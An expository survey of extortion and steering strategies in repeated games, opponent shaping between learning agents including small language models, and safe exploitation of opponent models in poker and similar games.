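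### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described policies that claim an unequal share of the gains from cooperation. One of them cooperates with probability 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 or 0, depending on the previous round. The table gives each player's gain relative to the −2 they would get from mutual defection:

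| Previous round (extorter's action first) | Extorter cooperates next | Change in its cooperation | Extorter's gain | Co-player's gain | Extorter's gain minus 3 × co-player's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.8 | −0.2 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1 | +2 | −7 |
| Defect, cooperate | 0.5 | +0.5 | +2 | −1 | +5 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column compares the extorter's chance of cooperating next with what it has just done, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Over a long game these changes average out to zero, since the extorter's rate of cooperation cannot keep rising or falling forever. The last column is always ten times the third, so it averages zero too. If s₁ is the extorter's average payoff per round and s₂ the co-player's, then

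s₁ + 2 = 3(s₂ + 2)

This holds whatever the co-player does, and Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory would not help it escape. They called such policies "zero-determinant" because their proof sets a determinant to zero. In general, the extorter chooses an extortion factor χ, which is 3 here, and changes its cooperation in proportion to its own gain minus χ times the co-player's gain. With χ = 1 and the largest possible changes, the result is tit-for-tat.

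Now suppose that the co-player is a learner that cooperates at some rate q in every round. The extorter then cooperates in 5q/7 of rounds, and the average payoffs are

s₁ = −2 + 9q/7  and  s₂ = −2 + 3q/7

The learner gains by cooperating more at every value of q, so it learns to cooperate fully. It then gets about −1.57 per round, which is the most it could get with any policy, and the extorter gets about −0.71.

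Press and Dyson also simulated learners that could adjust all four of their cooperation probabilities, against an extorter with a factor of 5. They tried many ways of climbing, and the learner always reached the extorter's preferred outcome, although they had no proof that this happens in every case. A greedier extorter gains surprisingly little, because it has to leave the learner some reason to cooperate:

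| Extortion factor | Extorter cooperates | Extorter's payoff | Learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 71% | −0.71 | −1.57 |
| 10 | 57% | −0.57 | −1.86 |
| very large | close to 50% | close to −0.5 | close to −2 |

A related policy fixes the co-player's average payoff. If a player cooperates with probability 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 after the same four outcomes, the co-player averages −1.5 whatever it does. Other probabilities can fix that average anywhere between −2 and −1. Press and Dyson suggest that a player could switch slowly between such policies to reward any habit it likes in the co-player, even one unrelated to the game.

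A learner that gives in to extortion correctly treats the extorter's policy as fixed and finds the best response to it, so it makes none of the modelling errors described so far. It loses out because the extorter could foresee that response. Press and Dyson contrast it with a co-player that has a "theory of mind", which expects the extorter to change its policy if extortion stops working. Such a co-player is in an ultimatum game. It can refuse to cooperate, which lowers both players' payoffs, in the hope of a better offer. Refusing is pointless if the extorter is in fact no longer watching its co-player.

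### People refuse to be extorted

People do refuse to be extorted. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 biology students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them their opponent was a program. Half faced an extortionate program, and the other half faced a generous one, which also links the two players' payoffs but never earns more than its co-player. In all conditions, the students would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

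The extorters earned more than the students they played, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extorters. The students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extorters and in 67.7% against generous programs. By the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extorter had stopped cooperating, compared with one in thirty of those facing a generous program. Against the stronger extorter, cooperating 10 percentage points less often cost a student about 1.1 cents per round and the program about 2.9 cents.

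Hilbe and colleagues interpret this as punishment motivated by fairness. They argue that slow learning cannot explain the gap, since both kinds of program were equally complicated and offered similar incentives to cooperate. However, some of the gap may be simple reciprocity, because extorters cooperate less often and the students cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time otherwise.

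How well extortion works against people depends heavily on the circumstances. In longer games where people knew they were playing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) found that it was also profitable when one player had more power than the other. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019), a bonus for whoever finishes ahead keeps extortion going. A designer therefore cannot count on human co-players either to give in to extortion or to resist it.

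### What a no-regret learner gives away

Many learning algorithms come with a guarantee called no-regret. Regret over T rounds is the difference between what the learner earned and what it would have earned by always playing the best single action, with the co-player's moves held fixed:

Regret = max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

Here aₜ and bₜ are the learner's and co-player's actions in round t, and u is the learner's payoff. An algorithm is no-regret if its expected regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the co-player does.

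In the prisoner's dilemma, this guarantee rules out extortion. Cooperating in any round earns the learner 1 less than defecting, so its regret for not always defecting equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. A no-regret learner must therefore stop cooperating almost entirely. That protects it from an extorter, but against tit-for-tat it leads to mutual defection.

Steering can gain a player more in other games. In one version of chicken, each driver gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. A driver who always goes straight will teach any no-regret learner to swerve, and so gets close to 3 per round. A payoff of 3 is the driver's Stackelberg value, the most that a player can get by publicly committing to a (possibly random) choice of action to which the other best-responds. This value is never lower than the player's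 payoff in a Nash equilibrium.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a player who knows the game can get arbitrarily close to the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant ("weakly dominated" in the paper). The player commits to a mix of actions very close to the Stackelberg mix, adjusted so that the desired reply is strictly the learner's best. Every other reply then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can choose other replies only in a vanishing share of rounds.

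Knowing more about the learning rule can be worth more than that. Many popular no-regret algorithms are "mean-based", meaning that they nearly always choose whichever action would have earned the most so far, much like fictitious play. Deng and colleagues give a game in which this can be exploited (the steering player chooses the row and its payoff comes first):

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
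| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The 0.1 stands for any small positive number. The steering player prefers the outcome Bottom and Right, but if it chooses Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the steering player chooses Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. By halfway, Left would have earned the learner 50 in total, Right 0 and Middle −500, so the learner has been choosing Left. After the switch to Bottom, Left's total falls to Right's within about 50 rounds, but Middle's total doesn't reach Right's until the end. The learner therefore chooses Right for about 450 rounds, and the steering player averages 0.9 per round. This average approaches 1 as the small number shrinks.

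The learner has no regret in this example, because it earned 0 overall and no single action played in every round would have earned more. But Middle would have earned it 450 in the 450 rounds in which it chose Right. No-swap-regret algorithms protect against this mistake. For each action, they compare what the learner earned in the rounds when it used that action with what any one replacement would have earned in those rounds, and they keep the average shortfall close to zero.

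Deng and colleagues proved that this stronger guarantee caps the steering player's average payoff at the Stackelberg value. If the learner has no swap regret, each action it uses must be nearly a best response to the steering player's average behaviour in the rounds where the learner chose that action. The steering player therefore cannot have averaged more than the Stackelberg value in those rounds, or across the whole game. Ordinary no-regret learning is enough for this cap when the learner has only two actions or when the game is zero-sum.

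The cap stops a co-player from getting more than it could by open commitment, but the co-player can still commit. A no-swap-regret learner may even make the right commitment easier to find. In an example game from *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), the number of rounds needed to find it grows polynomially with the number of actions against any no-swap-regret learner, but at least exponentially against mean-based learners. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) calls a steering player's shortfall from the Stackelberg value its "Stackelberg regret".

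A steering player can do worse when it faces several learners instead of one. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) describes a game with two no-regret learners in which the steering player gets strictly less than the Stackelberg value. That value is based on the learners responding with a Nash equilibrium between themselves, but no-regret learners may coordinate their actions in other ways.

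### Playing a game over whole learning runs

Deng and colleagues calculate the steering plan from the payoffs and the learning rule. A shaper can also discover a plan by trial and error, without needing a formula for how the co-player learns. Christopher Lu and colleagues introduced this approach in 2022 as model-free opponent shaping.

The method treats a whole learning run as one long game. The run consists of many episodes, and the co-player updates its policy after each one. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, explain that Lu's shaper has two parts. The inner part plays the episodes, and the outer part decides which policy the inner one should use next, given all the players' current parameters. A single move for the outer part is therefore an entire policy. It learns to maximise the total reward over the run:

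J = Σ over episodes e of Σ over rounds t of r(e, t)

A simple calculation shows why the length of the run matters. Suppose the co-player starts by cooperating half the time. After every episode, it changes its rate of cooperation by 0.1 times the slope of its payoff. If the shaper always defects, that slope is −1. Against the extortionate policy it is 3/7. The shaper's average payoff per round is then:

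| Episodes counted | Always defects | Extorts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.36 |
| 3 | −1.20 | −1.30 |
| 4 | −1.30 | −1.27 |
| 10 | −1.70 | −1.11 |

A shaper that counts only the first three episodes prefers to defect, while one that counts four or more prefers extortion. LOLA considers only one step of the co-player's learning, so it can miss a gain that takes this long to arrive.

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues built on the same idea in 2025 with learning-aware policy gradients. An ordinary policy gradient makes an action more likely if high rewards tend to follow it in the same episode. The learning-aware version, which requires no second derivatives, also counts rewards received after the co-player has updated its policy, possibly several times.

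*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) summarises how Meulemans's group explained the cooperation that results. A learning-aware agent learns to extort when it meets naive learners. When two learning-aware agents meet, they push each other from extortion towards cooperation, so training needs both kinds of encounter.

The second step depends on both players still learning. If two players both use the extortionate policy from the earlier example and never change it, they will eventually defect in the same round, and neither will cooperate again. Suppose one of them then cooperates once, and both return to their usual policy. This player loses 1 immediately, but the other player's reaction sets off a run of partly cooperative rounds. By the time both are defecting again, the first player has gained 1.25 on average over constant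 defection, and the other has gained 3.75. Each learner therefore has a reason to become more cooperative, even though the other gains more from it.

### Learning to cooperate without a separate naive learner

These methods separate naive learners, which update often, from shapers, which update rarely. In February 2026, Weis and colleagues at Google asked whether one agent could play both roles. A network with memory can adapt to its co-player during an episode through in-context learning, without changing its weights. This makes it a fast learner that others can steer. Its weights change more slowly, over many episodes, and through those changes it can learn to steer others.

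The experiments used the repeated prisoner's dilemma with 2 added to each of the payoffs used here, so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection 0. An episode lasted 100 rounds. Each learning agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a random memory-one policy, whose five cooperation probabilities were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent was not told which kind of co-player it faced, so it had to infer this from the co-player's moves.

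Weis and colleagues tested two training methods. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that treats co-players as part of the environment. The other was their own method, predictive policy improvement. It trains a small recurrent network p to predict the whole course of a game, including the agent's own actions, its observations (which reveal the co-player's actions) and the rewards. The agent then acts according to

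π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) · exp(β Q(h, a))

Here h is the history so far and p(a | h) is the network's prediction of the agent's own next action. Q(h, a) is the estimated reward from taking action a, which the agent calculates by using the network to simulate the next 15 rounds. The network therefore serves as the opponent model, the simulator and the starting point for the new policy. β was 0.01, so if one action is worth 10 points more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by only about 10%. After each batch of games, a fresh network trains on all the data collected so far, so that the improved behaviour becomes the new prediction. This cycle of play and retraining repeats 30 times.

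On average over ten random seeds, agents trained by either method ended up cooperating with each other. To find out why, Weis and colleagues reproduced the process in stages.

First they trained an agent only against random memory-one policies. Within an episode, it worked out what its co-player was doing and moved to a best response. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its adaptation within the episode. With predictive policy improvement, the extorter got about 0.9 per round, which was the larger share but less than the 1 it would have got from mutual cooperation. With A2C, it got about 1.25, close to the 1.29 that the extorter in the earlier example would get on this scale in the long run.

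Finally, they trained two extorters against each other. Each one's attempts to extort made the other cooperate more during the episode. The weight updates then reinforced this, and the pair moved towards mutual cooperation. This last stage was less reliable with A2C. The agents started to cooperate, but in some of the five runs they later fell back into mutual defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training.

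Two further experiments removed parts of the setup, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents played only against other learning agents, so they did not need to learn to adapt to different co-players. In the other, the agents still played against the mixed pool but were told at the start of each episode who their co-player was, including the exact probabilities if it used a memory-one policy. More accurate information about the co-player thus led to a worse outcome for both. An agent that knows it is facing another learner does not have to work out how that learner behaves, so it can learn a separate habit for such games. It then does not adapt in context, so the other agent cannot steer it.

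### How much depends on the pool and the game

The two failures show that the pool matters, but not what it has to contain. Weis and colleagues used one mixture, half learners and half uniformly random memory-one policies. Constant cooperation earns more than constant defection in the long run against only about 7% of these random policies, so the learners are unlikely to have learned to cooperate simply by practising on the pool and then carried that behaviour over to each other.

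Given the low figure, an agent trained on this pool has good reason to defect unless its co-player clearly reciprocates. With fewer random policies, or a pool of mostly unforgiving ones, the pressure to keep adapting might be weaker or might lead to different behaviour. Real co-players also remember more than one round and may try to disguise their strategies. For predictive policy improvement, though not for A2C, the experiment without the pool also changed the network's initial training data from games between memory-one policies to random moves, which confounds the result.

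Weis and colleagues accompany their experiments with a theory of predictive equilibrium, a state in which no agent could better predict the games that the agents' current policies produce. They prove that versions of it exist under fairly general conditions, for example if agents may randomise over networks. The proof does not establish whether agents cooperate in these equilibria. An agent can predict the games that occur accurately and still get a poor outcome, like the player who always defects against tit-for-tat.

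Weis and colleagues suggest that their result could extend to foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind current language models, because these already learn in context and train on very diverse data. That would be a big step up from the recurrent network they tested, which has 128 hidden units and chooses between two actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, being open to influence leads to cooperation because the easiest way to exploit an adaptive partner is to give it some reward for cooperating. It would be useful to repeat the experiment in chicken, where two players who each try to make the other yield may crash, as Hutter found with learning-aware agents.

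The same openness makes an agent exploitable when only the other side is trying to steer. The newcomer could extort the frozen agent because that agent had learned to play a best response to each co-player, exactly as its training rewarded. An agent trained on the mixed pool might meet an extorter that never adapts in return, and would then have to choose between a small share and none.

### Shaping between language models

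Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether one language model could steer another's training. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open-weight model that Google released in 2024. They chose each action by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D", without reasoning in words first. Each episode lasted 20 rounds.

The naive learner saw the rules and the previous round's actions, and PPO updated it after every episode. The shaper also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred, which carried over between episodes. The shaper was updated only after five episodes. These two differences let it learn from how the naive learner changed. Garcia Segura and colleagues call this method ShapeLLM.

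They used different payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma: 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects. Chicken had the payoffs given earlier. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each. A player who hunts hare gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 1 if both hunt hare, while hunting stag alone gives nothing. In a last variant of the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation to 6. The scores are averages per round in games played after training:

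| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, shaper prefers cooperation | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In chicken, each pair of naive learners settled on one driver going straight and the other swerving. The average is 2 because the driver who went straight varied between runs. The shaper always went straight while its co-player swerved. The shaper's results in the first three games hardly changed when the researchers picked action labels that made the co-player start out more or less cooperative.

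Extra information alone did not produce these results. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a naive learner the counts for the current episode, the results in the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies did not change. In chicken, the better-informed player scored 2.60 to the other's 1.38, but this advantage came from the models' initial preferences for certain labels. With different labels for the other player, the better-informed player always ended up swerving and scored 1.00 to the other's 3.00.

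Some of the scores require less sophisticated play than others. In chicken, a player who always goes straight will teach a competent learner to swerve, and always hunting stag works similarly in the stag hunt. The last variant is harder because the best response to unconditional cooperation is to defect. There the shaper must have made cooperation more rewarding than defection for the co-player, at least during training.

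The two most lopsided scores reflect the naive learner's weakness as much as the shaper's skill. In the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, even the greediest extorter could get at most about 3.67, because its victim could get at least 1 by defecting. The naive learner got only 0.10, because it cooperated in nearly every round while the shaper nearly always defected. In matching pennies, it lost almost every round, even though the shaper played heads and tails about equally often and any constant choice would have broken even. A no-regret learner could not keep losing like this. The naive learner's choices may have become so one-sided that it hardly ever tried the alternative and so had little to learn from.

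Garcia Segura and colleagues also had to adjust the training to get stable results. In matching pennies, they cut the naive learner's learning rate to a tenth of that used in the other games, because it otherwise settled on a predictable choice even without a shaper. The shaper's settings also varied between games and sometimes between co-players. Each shaper was tested with the partner it had trained with, so the scores don't show that it could steer a learner it hadn't trained with. The researchers leave open the possibility that larger language models that can reason before they act, or negotiate in words, might be harder to steer or better at steering.

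## The loss from answering a wrong model, and responses that limit it

A best response to a wrong opponent model can lose heavily. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is safe but ignores the model. Policies between these two make some use of the model and cap the possible loss.

### A biased rock-paper-scissors player

Suppose an agent models its opponent as playing rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The best response is to always play paper, which gains 0.25 per round on average. But if the model is wrong and the opponent always plays scissors, the agent loses 1 every round. The equilibrium policy, which plays each action with equal probability, earns 0 on average against any opponent.

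If the model is right with probability c and the agent otherwise meets its worst opponent, always playing paper earns 0.25c − (1 − c) on average, which is above 0 only if c is greater than 80%.

An agent can reduce the risk by playing paper in a random 10% of rounds and the equilibrium policy in the rest. Its exploitability is then 0.1, and its gain against the modelled opponent is 0.025. It can double this gain without increasing its exploitability by playing rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 1/3, 13/30 and 7/30. This second policy wins 0.2 per round against rock and loses 0.1 against either paper or scissors. The first policy also loses 0.1 against scissors but breaks even against paper, so it doesn't use all the risk that an exploitability of 0.1 allows.

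| Rock, paper, scissors | Exploitability | Gain if the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/10, 4/10, 3/10 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 1/3, 13/30, 7/30 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The first steps away from equilibrium bring the most gain for the exploitability they add. In rock-paper-scissors, playing paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third gives two-thirds of the maximum gain for one-third of the maximum exploitability.

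In 2004, Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed playing an epsilon-safe best response, which is the epsilon-safe policy that earns the most against the model. Their method of computing it was too slow for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors, the only game they applied it to.

### Best responses at the poker table

Johanson and colleagues measured the loss caused by a wrong opponent model in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states, so they computed their policies in a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical and has about 6.5 billion states.

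Researchers modelled seven poker programs, typically by watching each one play five million hands against a player that called and raised at random. This opponent was useful because it led the programs into many different situations. They counted how often a program took each action in each situation, and computed a best response to that program's frequencies. Each best response then played the full game against all seven programs and an eighth, CFR5, which is close to equilibrium.

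The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. The restricted Nash responses are more cautious policies based on the same models.

| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Average against all eight | Restricted Nash response: against that program | Average against all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
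| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 |

CFR5 won an average of 56 per hand without modelling any opponent. Against A60, CFR5 won only 93 per hand while the best response to A60 won 2,170, but that best response lost to every other program, by an average of 472. A60 is a weak program, yet it beat the best responses to all the other programs.

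Even a small error in the model reduced winnings substantially. The same algorithm produced S1239 and S1399, which differ only in how long it ran. The best response to S1399 won 75 against S1239, about 30% less than the 106 won by the response designed for S1239.

### Restricted Nash responses

Johanson and colleagues' remedy was to solve a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p on each hand and can otherwise play however it likes. The agent doesn't know which kind of hand it is playing. A restricted Nash response is the agent's strategy in an equilibrium of this game. With p = 0 it is ordinary equilibrium play, and with p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

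Every restricted Nash response is also an epsilon-safe best response. Let σ be the response and ε its exploitability. When the opponent is free, it plays whatever hurts σ the most, so σ earns v − ε on those hands, where v is the value of the game. Its overall payoff in the modified game is

p × u(σ, model) + (1 − p)(v − ε)

Now take any other policy σ′ that is also ε-safe. The free opponent can't push it below v − ε either, so σ′ earns at least

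p × u(σ′, model) + (1 − p)(v − ε)

σ is a best response to the opponent's behaviour in the modified game, so σ′ cannot earn more than σ there. The second terms are the same, so σ must do at least as well as σ′ against the model. Therefore, no policy with the same or lower exploitability can exploit the model more than σ does.

The calculation is practical because an ordinary equilibrium-finding algorithm can solve the modified game. Each poker response took less than a day to compute on a 2007 processor.

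The rock-paper-scissors example shows how p changes the agent's policy. If p is below two-thirds, the modelled part of the opponent's play contributes rock in less than a third of all rounds. The free part can then make all three actions equally common overall, so the agent has nothing to exploit and plays its equilibrium policy. Between two-thirds and eight-ninths, the agent plays rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds. It switches to constant paper only above eight-ninths. At p = 85%, the mix of rock and paper earns 0.09, compared with 0.06 for constant paper and 0 for equilibrium play.

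Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021), in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, point out a simple limit on the risk. Let G be the gain against the model above the value of the game, and E the exploitability. An equilibrium policy would earn at least v in the modified game, so the restricted Nash response must do so too. This gives pG ≥ (1 − p)E, or

E ≤ G × p / (1 − p)

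At p = 0.5, an agent never risks more than it expects to gain. However, G is the gain against the model, so if the real opponent differs from the model, the agent may take the risk and gain nothing.

For the poker experiment, Johanson and colleagues chose p separately for each opponent so that exploitability was about 100 in the simplified game. The response to A60 still won 582 against A60, and its overall average rose to 78, above the 56 of the near-equilibrium program, CFR5. That higher average came entirely from the games against A60. The restriction greatly reduced the loss from a wrong model, but equilibrium play was still better in that case: against the other seven programs, the restricted response averaged only 7, compared with 51 for CFR5.

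The response to S1399 now won 105 against S1239, only 6 less than the response built for S1239. Limiting exploitability had led the agent to exploit weaknesses that the two programs shared.

A player can also keep several responses and learn which to use during a match. Johanson and colleagues tested this with responses to four of the programs, using a standard algorithm that favours whatever has worked well so far. The 1,000-hand matches included two unfamiliar programs, BluffBot and Monash, which had come second and third in one event of a 2006 computer poker competition. When choosing among restricted Nash responses, the player won more against these two than near-equilibrium play did, but it did poorly against them when choosing among best responses. This is better evidence than the cross-table that the method is useful in practice, since an agent will rarely have a model of the exact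 opponent it meets.

### Trusting the model only where there are data

A restricted Nash response applies one level of trust to the whole model, even though an agent might have seen an opponent's opening bet thousands of times and never seen how it reacts to a large raise at the end of a hand. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) identifies three resulting problems. The test opponent was a slightly too aggressive poker program whose exploitability was only 28 in the simplified game.

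Restricted Nash responses can overfit. As p rose, they won more against the model but eventually won less against the actual program. They also need a lot of data. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable than equilibrium play. Even a million games of the program playing itself did not produce useful responses, because the program never reached many of the situations that a different opponent could create. In those situations, the model defaulted to predicting that the program would always call. A million games against a player that never folds did produce useful responses.

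Johanson and Bowling's solution, the data biased response, sets how much to trust the model separately at each of the opponent's decision points. If the agent has seen the opponent act n times at a decision point, the modified game forces the opponent to follow the model there with probability P(n) and lets it choose freely otherwise. P is zero at a decision point with no observations, so the agent prepares for the worst there and needs no default guess about how the opponent will act.

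They compared four choices of P. One trusted the model fully after a single observation, up to a maximum set in advance, and the second did so only after ten. The third raised trust in a straight line over the first ten observations. The fourth used the formula

P(n) = P_max × n / (s + n)

with s = 1. Here P_max is the maximum level of trust. The rule that needed only one observation still overfitted, so the default guess cannot have been the only problem. Frequencies based on a few observations were too unreliable as well. The other three rules did not overfit, even with P_max set to 1.

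Johanson and Bowling also varied the data used with the straight-line rule. Data from a hundred or a thousand games added very little profit, but also little exploitability if P_max was below 1. With this rule, self-play data became useful, though data from the player that never folds were still better.

The fourth rule also has a Bayesian interpretation when P_max is 1. Suppose the opponent raised in three of the four cases the agent saw, and s = 1. The agent assumes that the opponent raises at the observed 75% rate with probability 4/5 and chooses freely otherwise, so the agent prepares for any overall raising rate between 60% and 80%. A Bayesian whose prior had the weight of one observation would estimate a rate in the same range, with the exact value depending on the prior. The data biased response is the policy that does best under the least favourable such prior.

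*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* similarly uses a set of possible opponent policies that contains the true one with high probability. With high probability, the agent's expected payoff then stays above what it could guarantee without a model.

### Learning from hands that end in a fold

Johanson and Bowling's agent saw both players' cards after every observed game. In real poker, players who fold don't show their cards, so an agent often can't tell which situation its opponent was in. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) shows that when this happens, a common Bayesian method may never learn the opponent's policy, even if that policy stays fixed and the two play indefinitely.

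The method draws a small number of candidate policies before the match and weights them by how well they fit the opponent's play. When the opponent's true policy is not among the candidates, the weight usually ends up on one wrong candidate. This can happen even when a mixture of the candidates would be exactly right. In one of Ganzfried's examples, the opponent plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, and the three candidates average out to the same policy. But the candidate that plays them 20%, 40% and 40% of the time fits the data slightly better than either of the others. After 300 typical rounds, it is over 600 times as likely as the next best candidate. A best-responding agent will then always play scissors. It still averages 0 against this opponent, but its exploitability has risen from 0 to 1.

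Ganzfried's alternative searches the whole space of policies for the most probable one. When a hand ends in a fold and the agent can't see some of the cards, the method adds up the probabilities of all the ways the hand could have happened. Every local optimum of the optimisation problem is also a global one, so a standard gradient method can solve it.

He tested this in Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and one-dollar bets, against 100 randomly generated opponents for 3,000 hands each. By the end, the new method was earning $0.573 per hand, close to the $0.576 possible with perfect knowledge. The older method earned $0.557 with ten candidates, and the best equilibrium policy against each opponent averaged $0.173. Most of the benefit therefore came from having any reasonable model. Fixing the theoretical flaw added about 3%, though ten candidates would cover a large game much less well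 than they cover Kuhn poker.

The method is sure to find the true policy only if the agent keeps visiting every decision point, and an agent that always plays whatever currently looks best may avoid some of them. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) addresses this conflict by measuring how much hidden behaviour a player can uncover while keeping a guaranteed minimum payoff. Ganzfried also notes that a best response may not be robust when the model is inaccurate, and suggests a restricted Nash response as a possible alternative.

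### Risking only past winnings

A fixed exploitability limit does not depend on how the match has gone. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm proposed a method in 2015 that takes this into account, which Damer and Gini (2017) describe in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*. The agent starts with an equilibrium policy. If the opponent's mistakes give the agent more than the value of the game, the agent can try to exploit the opponent, but it never risks a larger expected loss than the expected gain it has already made. It can therefore still expect at least the value of the game over the whole match.

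Lucky wins don't count towards this budget. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random might beat rock with paper, but its expected payoff is 0 against every action, so it never earns anything that it could risk. An agent using this method would keep playing at random even against someone who always plays rock.

The method works only if the opponent can make mistakes that lower its payoff against equilibrium play. For example, if an opponent could also forfeit a round and lose 1, then after one forfeit the agent could use the 0.1-safe policy for at least ten rounds and still keep its guarantee.

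McCracken and Bowling's earlier method, safe policy selection, avoids the problem in rock-paper-scissors by adding a small allowance of 1/n in round n. The permitted exploitability in that round is

εₙ = εₙ₋₁ + 1/n + (expected payoff in the previous round − v)

If the budget starts at zero, the allowances add up to about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds, so the average expected loss is at most 0.0075 per round. The agent can therefore start exploiting a biased opponent immediately, and the average loss it risks shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer.

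An opponent can still exploit a large budget. Damer and Gini tested an opponent that played one strategy for 50 rounds while observing the agent, then switched to a best response to what it had seen. By then, the agents using safe policy selection had built up a large budget, and they kept playing their old responses until their predictions reflected the opponent's new strategy.

These guarantees are hard to apply in large games, where nobody knows an exact equilibrium policy. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) replaces the value of the game with the worst payoff that the agent's own approximate equilibrium policy could receive. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a related standard called adaptation safety, which requires that trying to exploit an opponent not make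 the agent more exploitable than it would otherwise be. If a poker program's normal policy could already lose 50 per hand to its worst opponent, the program may use its opponent model as long as its worst-case loss doesn't rise above 50. This standard is easier to satisfy than a limit measured from perfect play, but it guarantees little if the normal policy is poor.

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) combines restricted responses with a direct check of their risk. The agent computes the best response to each candidate policy in the original game, so it measures the risk before choosing how much to accept.

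### Mistakes beyond the search horizon

Programs for very large games usually look only a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. The estimate normally assumes both sides will play well from there on, so it leaves out any later mistakes the opponent model predicts.

*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) illustrates this with a game of Battleships on a two-by-two board, where each player has one single-square ship. The opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so the agent can guarantee a win by placing its ship there. An earlier method that looked one or two opponent moves ahead scored only 0.25, the value of the game, because it assumed the opponent would shoot well after that. It found the winning position only when it looked three opponent moves ahead.

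When the search reaches its limit, their own method has each player pick a complete policy for the rest of the game from a short list, instead of using a single estimate. In the part of the modified game where the opponent must follow the model, the opponent's list contains only the model. The agent can then take account of everything the model predicts, and in the small Battleships game it won every time at any search depth.

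The researchers also tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, against four simple opponents with predictable habits. It scored 2.3, 5, 4.2 and 5, compared with 1, 5, 1 and 3 for the earlier method. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, it scored only slightly higher than the earlier method, 2.54 to 2.48. In all these tests, the agent trusted its model completely. When the researchers also required safety, the agent still couldn't find an unexploitable policy, because its list contained only two policies for the rest of the game. A long enough list would solve this in theory, but even on a five-by-five Battleships board with two small ships, it would need about 10²⁵ entries.

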